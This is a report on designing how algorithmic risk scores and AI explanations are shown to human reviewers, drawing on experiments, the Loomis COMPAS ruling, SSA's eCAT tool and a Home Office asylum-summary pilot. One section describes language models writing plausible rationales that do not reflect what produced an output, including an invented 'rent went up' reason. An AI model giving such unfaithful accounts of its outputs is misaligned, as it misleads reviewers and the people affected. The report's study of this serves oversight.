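The last column shows *factor contributions*, here measured against the average claim. A quarter of all claims lack the payslip, so the average claim gets 24 × 0.25 = 6 points for that entry. This claim gets 24, so the contribution is 18. The five contributions add up to 47.5, the difference between this claim's score of 74 and the average score of 26.5.

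The last entry lowers the total because the claimant has never had an overpayment, while the average claim gets 5.2 points for this factor. A screen that listed only "earlier overpayment" among the main factors could make her look like a repeat case. "No earlier overpayment: 5 points below average" would be much clearer.

Most models aren't simple sums, so software has to estimate each factor's contribution. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the main methods for models that read text. Some delete or replace one word at a time and measure the change in the output. LIME, a widely used method, builds a simple model that approximates the complicated one for inputs close to the case being explained. A factor's *Shapley value* is the average amount it adds to the output across all combinations of the other factors.

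Even correctly calculated contributions can mislead. For example, a model might add 20 points only if a claimant both lacks a payslip and has a second employer. Measured against a claim with a payslip and no second employer, Shapley values assign 10 points to each factor. A caseworker might expect the score to drop by 10 when the payslip arrives, but it drops by 20.

### Why a contribution is not a cause

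A missing payslip can add 24 points to the score even if missing payslips don't cause overpayments. In another invented office, 100 claimants work irregular hours and 400 work regular hours. Irregular hours make it harder to report income correctly and to collect payslips. In the irregular group, 40% have an overpayment and 60% lack a payslip, compared with 5% and 10% in the regular group. Within each group, claimants with and without a payslip are equally likely to have an overpayment.

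| | Claimants | With an overpayment | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payslip missing | 100 | 26 | 26% |
| Payslip on file | 400 | 34 | 8.5% |

A model without information about working hours will give many points for a missing payslip, since the overpayment rate is three times as high without one. But the same 60 people would have been overpaid even if the office had obtained every payslip. The payslips might still help the office find the overpayments, which is a good reason to ask for them.

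*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives a starker example, in which a model that predicted deaths in intensive care treated a priest's visit as a strong sign that the patient would soon die. Keeping priests away would save nobody, and the prediction would become less reliable if hospitals changed their visiting habits. Similarly, once the benefits office has every payslip on file, that entry can no longer distinguish one claim from another.

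Designers should therefore write on the screen that an entry "raised the score", never that it is "the reason for the overpayment". The distinction matters most when a reviewer decides what to do. A judge who sees that unemployment raised a defendant's score might order him to find a job, even though the score is not evidence that a job would keep him from missing court.

### Similar cases and small changes

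Past cases are easy to understand, but showing only a handful can badly distort a caseworker's idea of the risk. If the true overpayment rate is 30%, a sample of five similar claims will include three or more overpayments about one time in six. A caseworker who sees three out of five may conclude that the risk is 60%. The developer also decides what counts as similar, and two claims may match on every recorded entry but differ in an important detail that wasn't recorded. An office that shows past cases should also show the overpayment rate for all 150 claims in the band.

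The smallest change that alters an output may be useless to the reviewer. For the claim with 74 points, the smallest change that brings the score below 70 is to remove the 12 points for the late form. But nobody can change the fact that the form arrived late. The caseworker would learn more from the larger change, adding the payslip, because the entry may be out of date. A developer should restrict the search to entries that could be wrong or could still change.

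The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment with 118 people who weren't medical experts. Those who saw how an image would have to differ for the AI to change its answer reported better understanding, more trust and more satisfaction than those who saw two other kinds of explanation. These ratings don't measure whether participants would notice a wrong diagnosis.

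### A visible formula can make errors harder to notice

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people catch more of a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. They ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 members of the US public, who estimated the prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood with help from a model. The model used either two or eight facts about each flat, and participants either saw its formula or didn't. Everyone saw all eight facts, and the displayed predictions were the same in all but one case, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

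The formula was fitted to sales data and added $350,000 per bathroom. This worked well for ordinary flats but made no sense for a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the researchers invented as a test. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-fact formula were the best at predicting the model's output. But people who saw a formula corrected the inflated price of the three-bathroom flat less than people who saw none. They also did worse on a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms. On that flat, people without a model made better estimates than people with one.

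The second experiment, with cheaper flats and 750 new participants, had similar results. The other two experiments suggest why seeing the formula was a disadvantage. When people estimated every price before they saw the model, those with the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When the screen pointed out that a flat had an unusual layout, the disadvantage almost disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore think the extra detail distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms.

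A caseworker knows more about benefits than these participants knew about Manhattan flats, so she might notice more. Still, an office that shows the points table should also flag unusual combinations, such as "This claimant has two employers with the same address". The warning directs her to a fact about the claim that the formula may handle badly.

### Explanations can raise agreement with wrong outputs

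Many early experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one experiment, people working alone identified fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time, the AI did so 87.0% of the time, and people with the AI's help reached 74.6%. Anything that makes people agree with such an AI will raise their accuracy, even if they never read the explanation.

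Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school entrance test. Some people worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw explanations. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words or sentences. For the logic questions, it was a short argument written by a person.

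Seeing the AI's answer and confidence improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations did not significantly improve it further. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the highlighted words were right 88% of the time. Explanations generally made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

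The book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence, perhaps because most people could easily spot those mistakes. Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting evidence for the opposite answer when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed less with the AI's low-confidence answers, but their overall accuracy didn't improve, since doubting an answer doesn't help much if one can't find the right one.

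Clinicians had similar difficulties in Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. In this randomised study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Each clinician was assigned two patients without AI, three with a standard model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also got explanations.

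| What clinicians saw | Change from the 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost because of the biased model, and this could easily be chance. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, which is consistent with a moderate benefit but not a full recovery.

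The explanations were heatmaps that marked the parts of the chest X-ray the model relied on. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model tended to predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, and the heatmap could show that it was relying on low bone density. That should have been a strong warning, but to act on it, a clinician has to know what the heatmap means, notice that the marked area is irrelevant to pneumonia, and make the diagnosis without the model's help.

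Specialists may gain little from heatmaps even when the AI is sound. The review of medical imaging also describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The second increase was not statistically significant.

An office can test fairly easily whether its staff use factor contributions at all. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which researchers shuffled the contributions behind a recommended insulin dose without telling the clinicians. If caseworkers find a shuffled list as convincing as the real one, the real one isn't informing their decisions.

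### The verification argument

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the output. For example, finding out whether a maze has a way through takes a long search, but if the AI draws the path, anyone can check it in seconds. Most explanations describe how the system reached its answer, which is little help to someone who wants to know whether the answer is right.

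Even a poor system can be useful if its answers are easy to check. Suppose a person sorting images into 1,000 categories is right 80% of the time and the AI only 10%. If the AI's explanations always show whether it is right, she can accept its correct answers and sort the rest herself, which raises her accuracy to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%.

The check also has to cost less than doing the work again. Let a decision from scratch take *s* minutes, a check take *k* minutes, and the output be right with probability *p*. If the check is conclusive, a reviewer who always checks first spends *k* + (1 − *p*) × *s* minutes on average. This is less than *s* whenever

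*k* < *p* × *s*

If a claim takes 20 minutes to work out from scratch and the system is right 80% of the time, checking the system's answer first saves time on average if the check takes less than 16 minutes. If the system is right only 30% of the time, the check must take less than 6 minutes.

A hurried reviewer can also save time by accepting the output without checking it. Vasconcelos and Jörke (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort and benefits of thinking about an explanation against those of relying on the AI. They varied the effort and benefits in a maze task and found that explanations reduced over-reliance under some conditions. Designers can therefore influence over-reliance by making outputs easier to check, since it doesn't come only from a fixed bias.

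Fok supports the argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In 24 of them, the explanation didn't allow people to verify the AI's answer. In 21 of those 24, people and AI together did no better than the better of the two alone. In the other three, they did better than either alone, but it was unclear whether the explanations had helped, because people had also achieved this when shown only the AI's answers and confidence. In the remaining five results, the explanation allowed verification, and people and AI together did better than either alone in all five.

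This pattern is impressive, but the theory and the judgments about which explanations allowed verification come from the same paper. Knowing that an explanation worked can make people more inclined to call it verifiable, so the theory needs to be tested on other results.

The flat-price example fits this well. The formula let people check the model's arithmetic, which was never wrong. The heatmaps are harder to classify because they didn't confirm a diagnosis but could have shown that a model was relying on bones. Clinicians still didn't benefit from them. Fok expects this kind of information to help little, partly because a system can be right for the wrong reason and partly because a reviewer who rejects its answer has saved no work.

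### A benefit without direct verification

The quality scores in *Believing without Seeing* are a more serious challenge. People judged an AI's answers to questions about photographs they couldn't see. When they saw a quality score beside the AI's explanation, their accuracy rose by 11.1 percentage points on one set of questions, and they believed wrong answers 15.4 points less often. On a strict reading of the argument, nothing about the explanations should have helped, because people couldn't check the answers or do the task themselves.

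Software calculated the score in two steps. First, a language model turned the explanation into yes-or-no questions about the photograph, and a model with access to the photograph answered them. The share of "yes" answers measured how well the explanation matched the photograph. Then another model measured how strongly the explanation supported the chosen answer over the alternatives. The score that worked best was the product of these two measurements.

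In one example, the AI said a photograph showed noon when it showed the afternoon. It mentioned a clock but not the time on it. Only half of the details in its explanation passed the check (0.50), and the explanation supported "afternoon" almost as well as "noon" (0.57). The product of the two measures is about 0.29.

The benefit therefore still came from verification, though a machine did it. This suggests a broader argument, that an explanation helps if it gives the reviewer reliable information about whether this particular output is right. However, the checking model has to be good. Across the versions the researchers tested, the calibration of the scores accounted for about 60% of the variation in people's accuracy. The accuracy figures exclude cases in which people answered "unsure".

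An office could apply the same idea to written rationales by having software check each statement against the claim file. Listing the statements that passed and failed would probably be better than giving a single number, because the caseworker could look up the failures. In the experiment, such lists did at least as well as the score for details in the photograph. But people were less accurate when the alternative answers were described in words than when they were given a number.

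### Evidence in the same window

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) studied what people do when they have access to both a rationale and the underlying evidence. In the study, 208 online workers reviewed eight claims, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as its construction uses. A language model had judged each claim true or false, and the researchers chose the claims so that half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

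All three groups saw the verdict and the model's certainty, and could open two evidence documents with a click. One group also got a rationale for the verdict, another got an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and the third got no real explanation.

| | Rationale for the verdict | Explanation of certainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
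| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's verdict, whether it was right or wrong. But people without an explanation were much more likely to open all the documents, so the explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading. When asked what they based their decisions on, people named the evidence most often, in 68% of cases. Those who trusted the AI more relied less on the evidence and more on the explanations.

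Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let people assess the AI's output successfully, whichever explanation they got. The experiment can't quite show this, because every group had the evidence, so there was no comparison to measure how much it helped. People also still used more than a third of the AI's wrong verdicts.

The result fits the idea that even a little extra effort affects whether people check sources. In earlier experiments with links to outside websites, people opened only 10–28% of the sources. Here, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. The task also differed in other ways, but one click within the same window clearly takes less effort than searching another site. An office that wants its caseworkers to read a payslip should let them open it beside the score.

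Readers can also use the rationale and the evidence together. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." Only someone who can compare the rationale with the evidence can do this. Others wanted to know where the evidence came from, because the researchers had removed the names of the sources. Without those names, some treated statistics as a sign of reliability. A case file should always show who wrote each document and when.

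These participants were members of the public. Judges and caseworkers may read a written rationale more critically, or have less time to read it. The clinicians and neurosurgeons in the medical studies saw heatmaps instead.

### What a reviewer can verify about a prediction

Facts are much easier to verify than forecasts. A fact-checker can check what a professor said about windmills, but a judge can't verify today that a defendant will miss court in March. Fok accepts that chance limits what any explanation can achieve in such cases. He also suggests judging the strategy of relying on the system, so that reliance is appropriate if the system can be expected to do better than the reviewer, even if the output turns out to be wrong.

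The judge can still verify the prediction's inputs. In the bail example, 3 of the defendant's 8 points came from a pending charge. If the screen shows those points next to the court's record of the charge, she can quickly check whether it was still pending. A benefits caseworker can often verify the output too, because a payslip may show that an overpayment has already happened.

The argument therefore supports a modest explanation for risk scores, one that shows each influential entry next to the record it came from. It gives little support to heatmaps or long descriptions of the model.

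### When people can predict a complex system

Experienced reviewers may learn to anticipate a system without any explanation. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) argue in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact* that people can do this if the system's underlying concept comes readily to mind, forms a single idea, and matches their own understanding of it.

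To test this, they showed 1,250 people political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without explaining how it ranked them. Participants then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Participants predicted best when the algorithm met all three conditions, even if it was a large language model. When it failed a condition, their predictions were close to guesses, even if it only counted certain words.

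A caseworker could probably predict which letters a complex system would flag if it looked for reports of a new job. She would struggle to predict a risk score from a short formula that combines late forms, payslips and employers, because these don't form one idea. A vendor therefore shouldn't assume that a short formula will be easier to anticipate than a large model.

Being able to predict an output also doesn't mean knowing whether it is right. The people who best predicted the flat-price model's outputs were no better at correcting them. If a caseworker can predict a system's outputs because it applies a concept the same way she does, she may make the same mistakes.

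### Whether a written rationale gives the real reason

A rationale is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the output. Sun distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how sensible the rationale seems to a reader, and from utility, which is whether it helps the reader with their task. A language model can write a clear and persuasive rationale that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

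A model's rationale may not show what produced its answer, whichever the model writes first. If the answer comes first, the rationale may only justify it after the fact. If the reasoning comes first, it can influence the answer, but features of the file that the reasoning doesn't mention may influence it too. Researchers have developed measures of faithfulness, but they also have to test whether those measures are reliable, one of the subjects of Sun's thesis.

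The problem is worse if one system produces the score and another writes the explanation. Suppose the points table gives a claim a score of 74, and a language model is given only that score and the claim file. It might write that the score is high because the claimant's rent went up. Rent isn't in the table, so this explanation is false, even if it sounds convincing. The vendor should give the language model the actual contributions to the score and check automatically that the text mentions no other factors.

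A buyer can also test a rationale by changing the facts it cites. If the stated reason is the missing payslip, the buyer can add the payslip and run the claim again. If the output stays the same, the payslip probably wasn't decisive. The buyer should also change facts the rationale leaves out, such as the claimant's age, because an unmentioned factor could be the real reason. If rationales fail these tests, that is a good reason to leave them off the screen. Passing a few tests doesn't prove that every rationale is faithful.

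Fok considers faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision, and this view has some merit. If a rationale correctly says that a letter in the file reports a second job, the caseworker can read the letter and act on it, even if it did not affect the score. But she may also have to tell the claimant why the system rated the claim as risky, and giving the letter as the reason would then be false, however useful it was to her. An auditor looking for discrimination also needs the real reasons for the rating.

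The screen should therefore keep the two kinds of statement apart. Under "What raised the score", it could list the four entries with their points and link each entry to its source record. Under "Found in the file", it could show the language model's statements, each with the passage that supports it. If the software can't find a supporting passage, it should leave the statement out.

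## Arrange the case document

The reviewer sees a score in a report or on a screen, alongside warnings, file summaries, links and boxes to fill in. The designer of this case document decides what she reads first, what appears beside the score, what she has to click to see and what she never sees.

### What US courts receive

Media Mobilizing Project (now Movement Alliance Project) interviewed US jurisdictions, mostly between 2017 and 2019, about who sees a defendant's pretrial risk score and in what form. Some courts gave the judge the raw score and even a breakdown of the factors. Others gave only a risk level and a recommendation. A judge needs the breakdown to check the entries behind the score.

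In 20 of the 32 jurisdictions the group counted, the judge and the lawyers on both sides could see the results. In three, only pretrial staff could see them. Timing also varied. In Alachua County, Florida, both sides first heard the scores in open court at the arraignment. In Connecticut, staff presented the recommendation orally, and the defence could ask for a copy but not keep it.

Late disclosure makes the judge's job harder too. The defence lawyer is often the one who knows that a record is out of date, but she can't check it if she first hears the score a minute before the decision. A court that sends both sides the factors a day earlier may get its data corrected with very little extra work.

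### The facts and the ruling in Loomis

*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin Supreme Court decision, is the best-known US judgment on presenting risk scores to judges. Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. Under the plea agreement, the judge could still consider the three dismissed charges at sentencing.

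The judge ordered a presentence report, which came with a COMPAS assessment. A bar chart showed high scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, for the risk of pretrial misconduct, of any reoffending and of violent reoffending. According to the report, which included a warning about their use, the scores were for choosing people for programmes and planning their supervision, and were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison.

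The prosecutor nevertheless presented the high scores as factors in sentencing. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him "as an individual who is at high risk to the community". The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. The two consecutive sentences totaled six years of confinement and five of supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentence. His expert witness testified that judges couldn't tell which population COMPAS had compared a defendant with, or even whether it came from Wisconsin. Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process in three ways, and the court rejected all of them:

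- **Accuracy.** Northpointe kept the weights of the factors secret, so Loomis said he couldn't check the score. The court replied that he had seen the same report as the judge and could verify the 21 listed answers about his record, such as his 12 earlier arrests.
- **An individual sentence.** Loomis objected that COMPAS describes groups. The court accepted this, but held that a judge may consider the score along with other factors if it doesn't determine the result.
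- **Sex.** The two sides couldn't agree on how COMPAS used sex, because the method was secret. The court held that using it made the scores more accurate, and found no proof that the judge had relied on it in sentencing.

The answer on accuracy is only partly convincing. Loomis could show that he had 11 arrests instead of 12, but neither he nor the judge could tell whether the correction would change his score.

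The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS. Judges may use the score to help divert low-risk offenders from prison, assess whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, or set the conditions of supervision. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised in the community. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

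Two justices wrote separate opinions in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*. Roggensack stressed that a court may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Abrahamson wanted judges who consider such a tool to set out a meaningful process of reasoning on the record.

### The written cautions

Any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must carry a written advisement that lists these limits, and the advisement should include five cautions. The right-hand column of the table shows what a judge might still want to know after reading each caution.

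| Caution in the advisement | What the judge might still ask |
|---|---|
| The developer's claim to secrecy has prevented disclosure of how COMPAS weighs factors and determines scores | Which entries raised this score most? |
| The scores use group data, so they identify high-risk groups and not a particular high-risk individual | How many people in this group reoffend? |
| Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher-risk | How large is the difference, and does it affect this defendant? |
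| COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin | What is the reoffending rate in Wisconsin? |
| The developer intended COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing | Which part of this sentence can it inform? |

The list of limits answers the last question fairly well. The other cautions give the judge reasons to doubt the score, but no indication of how much to doubt it. They also describe the tool rather than the defendant, so every report carries the same text. A judge who has read it a hundred times will probably skip it. The court did expect the list to change, for example when someone completed a Wisconsin study.

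Wisconsin's corrections department had already explained that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and past failures on supervision will score medium or high for violence even without a violent offence. A report on such a person could carry a more useful warning next to the bar: "No violent offence on record. This score reflects his age, unemployment, early first arrest and failures on supervision."

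### Whether the warnings change decisions

Loomis's own case isn't encouraging. His report already carried a warning against using the scores to decide on prison, yet the judge cited them when he ruled out probation. The Supreme Court concluded that the judge knew the scores' limits and gave the scores little or no weight. The judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without them. That may be true, but he said it after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and people can't always tell what influenced them.

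The limits are also hard to apply. A judge may use the score to help decide that a defendant can't be supervised safely in the community, but not to decide to send him to prison. When the choice is between probation and prison, the two decisions are nearly the same. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that the court gives judges conflicting guidance by praising risk assessments as reliable while warning of their errors and biases. It also argues that judges probably can't limit a score's influence as the court expects.

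A limited search found no experiment on whether warnings like these change judges' decisions. The Dane County trial, also in Wisconsin, didn't test a warning. Anyone who tests one should look at different groups separately. In the trial's early data, Imai and colleagues found hints that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky.

A court should therefore treat the advisement as a legal minimum. It is easy to include, but there is no good evidence that it protects a defendant from a misleading chart on the same page.

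### How required fields shape reasoning

The boxes in a document can also influence a reviewer. In 2009, the US Social Security Administration (SSA) began introducing the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT) nationwide for examiners who make the first decision on disability claims. The tool led examiners through a series of questions and made no predictions. According to SSA's *Recording Information using the Disability Case Processing System (DCPS)*, an instruction archived in 2024, eCAT no longer exists and DCPS has replaced it. But federal inspectors documented in detail how eCAT affected examiners' work.

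The law sets out five questions for adult disability claims. Is the claimant doing substantial work? Is her impairment severe? Does it match or equal one on an official list? Can she do her past work? Can she do any other work? The examiner stops as soon as one answer settles the claim. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (2011) explains that the tool, eCAT, chose its questions according to earlier answers. If an examiner entered that the claimant was working, eCAT displayed questions about the work. Otherwise it displayed different questions, so a wrong entry near the start could lead to the wrong ones. Most staff in the offices the inspectors visited had to use eCAT.

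The required answers reduced omissions. In *The Effects of the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (2011), the SSA Office of the Inspector General checked 500 claims for four points that policy required examiners to address where relevant, such as whether the claimant's account of her symptoms was credible. It found 11 omissions in the 134 claims decided without eCAT and none in the 366 decided with it.

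The inspectors checked whether the examiner had addressed each point, not whether she was right. A judge or legal adviser who handled appeals complained that the "cookie-cutter approach" made it too easy to give quick answers without much comment. Examiners approved 39% of claims with eCAT and 50% without it. The form may have contributed to that difference, but the claims were not randomly assigned.

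Some examiners didn't follow the order of the questions. In one state agency, SSA's eCAT team had trained only one of four offices. The other three reported that most examiners decided the claim first and filled in eCAT afterwards, so the record didn't always contain the full reasoning. A judge who read such a record would see a step-by-step analysis that never took place. The same can happen in a benefits office if caseworkers complete the "reasons" box after stopping a payment.

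### What a court later sees

At the end, eCAT produced an explanation of the decision for the file, and judges used it on appeal. Of the 52 judges and advisers who answered the inspectors' questions, 36 found its documentation sufficient. But one of them said it was hard to tell whether a doctor or an examiner had written an assessment. This mattered because a judge had to consider a doctor's assessment as a medical opinion but could give no weight to an examiner's. Some appeal decisions stated that the file had no medical opinion when the eCAT explanation contained one.

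The Social Security Administration's current rules for children's claims partly address this problem. *Explaining Title XVI Childhood Disability Evaluation Determinations* (2026) requires a signature from each medical or other consultant who took part. The consultant in charge must also affirm that they considered all relevant factors and evidence, but this doesn't mean they discussed each one. A judge can therefore tell who is responsible for the findings, but may learn less about how the consultants reached them.

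Replacing the software also moved some of the reasoning. Examiners had used a dedicated text box in eCAT to explain whether a claimant's job skills would transfer to other work, but in DCPS they put this in the general case notes. An assessment of someone's mental capacity for work could go into a DCPS box marked "optional". The Social Security Administration's *Required Written Analysis for a Failure to Follow Prescribed Treatment Determination* (2024) lists three places for the same analysis, depending on whether the claim was in eCAT, in DCPS or on paper. A judge who looks in the wrong place may conclude that nobody did the analysis.

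Software can also keep reasoning out of the record. Talbert (2026) argues in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* that if a mandatory system leaves out a line of reasoning that the law allows, a court cannot know why it is missing. His strongest example comes from immigration detention, where officials removed "release" from the recommendations a tool could make. One study estimated that this halved the number of releases.

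Talbert's eCAT example is weaker. A later version stopped examiners from basing a decision on one vocational rule, but SSA made the change to keep them from using the rule inadvertently, so it may have prevented mistakes. Talbert also describes eCAT as still in use, but his argument doesn't depend on that because it applies to any required form.

Suppose the benefits office makes caseworkers choose a reason for each decision from a list: "income not declared", "document missing" or "change of circumstances". A caseworker who thinks the tax record is out of date has to choose something else, and a tribunal will later read a reason that wasn't hers. The office should add a free-text option and keep a copy of each version of the form, so that a tribunal can see which options she was given.

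### Summaries written by language models

A language model can condense a 50-page file to one page, but it may leave out an important fact, lose the source of a statement, or present a guess as confidently as a date of birth.

Suppose an interviewer asks an asylum applicant whether she left her country because of a debt. She says yes and adds that two policemen had come to her house. The summary reads, "The applicant left because of a debt." This omits the policemen, who could be central to her claim. The caseworker can't tell that the interviewer suggested the debt, or where in the transcript to look. The sentence also presents her account as established fact.

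The results from eCAT suggest a partial remedy for omissions. The office could give the summary fixed headings, such as "contact with police" and "threats to family", and require either a statement with a page number or "nothing found" under each one. "Nothing found" can still be wrong, but it gives the caseworker a specific claim to check. Fixed headings will miss anything their designer didn't think of, so the summary also needs an open heading.

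### The Home Office's asylum pilot

The UK Home Office tested a tool that summarises asylum interviews and described the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). In two eight-week phases in 2024, decision-makers with the tool logged 334 cases and a comparison group logged 95. Those with summaries reviewed the transcript 23 minutes (32%) faster on average.

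Specialists checked every summary before anyone used it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, which would otherwise have reached decision-makers. The ministry found no sign that the tool affected the quality of decisions, but it tested only summaries that had passed this check. Each usable summary would save the ministry 23 minutes. Because 9% are removed, the average saving would be about 21 minutes per summary checked, and it would disappear if a specialist needed longer than that for each check.

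The specialists may also have missed some errors. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) cites a report by another outlet, Context, that half of the caseworkers who tested the tool said it had given them incorrect information. This doesn't mean that half of the summaries were wrong. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that nobody outside the ministry knows how the faulty 9% were distributed by nationality, language or complexity. The faults would be more worrying if they mostly affected applicants who spoke through an interpreter.

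The designers left out links to the transcript to keep the pilot technically simple. Some decision-makers said that they saved little time as a result, presumably because they had to search for the passages themselves. The ministry also tested a search tool for country policy that did give references. Of its users, 79% were confident in its accuracy. The other 21% were not clearly confident, compared with 23% who were "not fully confident" in the interview summaries. References apparently did little to increase confidence, though the two tools were used for different tasks. References are mainly useful for checking a statement, ideally with one click in the same window, as in Warren and colleagues' experiment.

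The pilot offers less guidance on length. Only 42% of survey respondents (about 11 of 26) thought the summary gave them the right amount of information. The evaluation doesn't report how many of the others wanted more and how many wanted less. An office could avoid choosing one length for everybody by showing a few lines under each heading and letting the caseworker expand them. It should keep the headings in the same order in every case so that she notices when one is empty.

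None of the 11 people interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, but interviews can miss such effects. A Home Office minister told Parliament that the tool is only an aid and that decision-makers can't use it to decide a claim (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). Even so, a summary that leaves out the policemen could affect the decision by changing what the decision-maker looks for in the transcript. In another written answer, also titled *Asylum*, the Home Office said it had not yet introduced the tool in ordinary casework.

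Applicants could spot many omissions. But according to a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law website, the ministry doesn't show applicants the tools' output or even tell them that it uses AI. Loomis at least had a list of 21 answers that he could correct. If an office shows applicants the summary of their interview before it decides, they can check it.

### A layout in five layers

The case document should present information in the order in which the reviewer needs it.

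| Layer | Content | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The outcome and the period, in words | Top line |
| 2 | The rate for similar cases, both counts and the rate for all cases | Directly below, with the rate as the largest figure |
| 3 | Limits that apply to this case | Beside the rate |
| 4 | Evidence, with the source of each item | Same screen, with documents that open alongside |
| 5 | System documentation | Behind a link |

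The outcome comes first because the reviewer can't interpret a rate without knowing which outcome it refers to. The limits come before the evidence because they affect how much weight she should give the rate. If she is supposed to make her own judgement first, the screen can open with the fourth layer and hide the rate until she has recorded her view.

Designers can put a fact on the screen if it would change what the reviewer does in that particular case, and behind the link if it wouldn't. For example, a reviewer might act differently on learning that the software couldn't read one letter, but probably not on learning how many claims were in the training data, so that number belongs in the model card. The low use of the HTI-1 source attributes suggests that important facts shouldn't be behind the link at all.

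The designer should remove general warnings such as "AI can make mistakes", which take up space in every case document without helping anyone decide the case. A court bound by *Loomis*, however, has to keep the advisement that ruling requires. The designer should also replace words that judge the person, such as "evasive" or "non-compliant", with a statement of what happened.

Each machine-written passage needs its own label, because a single notice at the bottom of the page doesn't show which sentences it covers. "Written by software from the letter of 3 March" is better than "AI-generated" because it also gives the source. If a caseworker edits the passage, the label should show her name and the date. Otherwise, a judge won't be able to tell the software's work from the caseworker's, just as the judges couldn't tell a doctor's assessment from an examiner's.

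The document should also separate facts from inferences. A statement can be treated as a fact if the caseworker could confirm it by opening one document. "The form arrived nine days late" is a fact because the form has a date stamp, while "She is hiding income" is an inference. When a claim comes from another person, the text should identify that person, as in "according to her employer".

### One entry, rewritten

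This invented entry is for the high-band claim that scored 74 points:

> **HIGH RISK: 74/100 (AI confidence 90%)**
> The claimant has failed to declare her new income and probably has two jobs. She has a history of non-compliance. Suspension recommended. This text was generated by AI and may contain errors. Please use your own judgement.

Nobody has investigated anything, although the entry sounds like the result of an investigation. The only information in the file about the claimant's income is that her March payslip is missing. The "history of non-compliance" is one late form. The entry omits that she has never had an overpayment. The chance of an overpayment is 30%, and neither the 74 nor the 90% represents it.

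The same claim could look like this:

| Part of the screen | Text |
|---|---|
| Outcome and period | Overpayment within 12 months |
| Similar claims | **30%**: of 150 claims in this band, 45 had an overpayment and 105 did not. Rate for all claims: 10% |
| Limits in this case | The software could not read a handwritten letter of 9 March. The entry "second employer" may be out of date. Without it, the claim would move to the band with a 10% rate |
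| What raised the score | March payslip missing (document checklist, 2 April); changed job (employer's letter, 3 March, page 2); two employers on record (tax record, 14 March); form nine days late (date stamp, 10 April) |
| What lowered the score | No earlier overpayment (payment history) |
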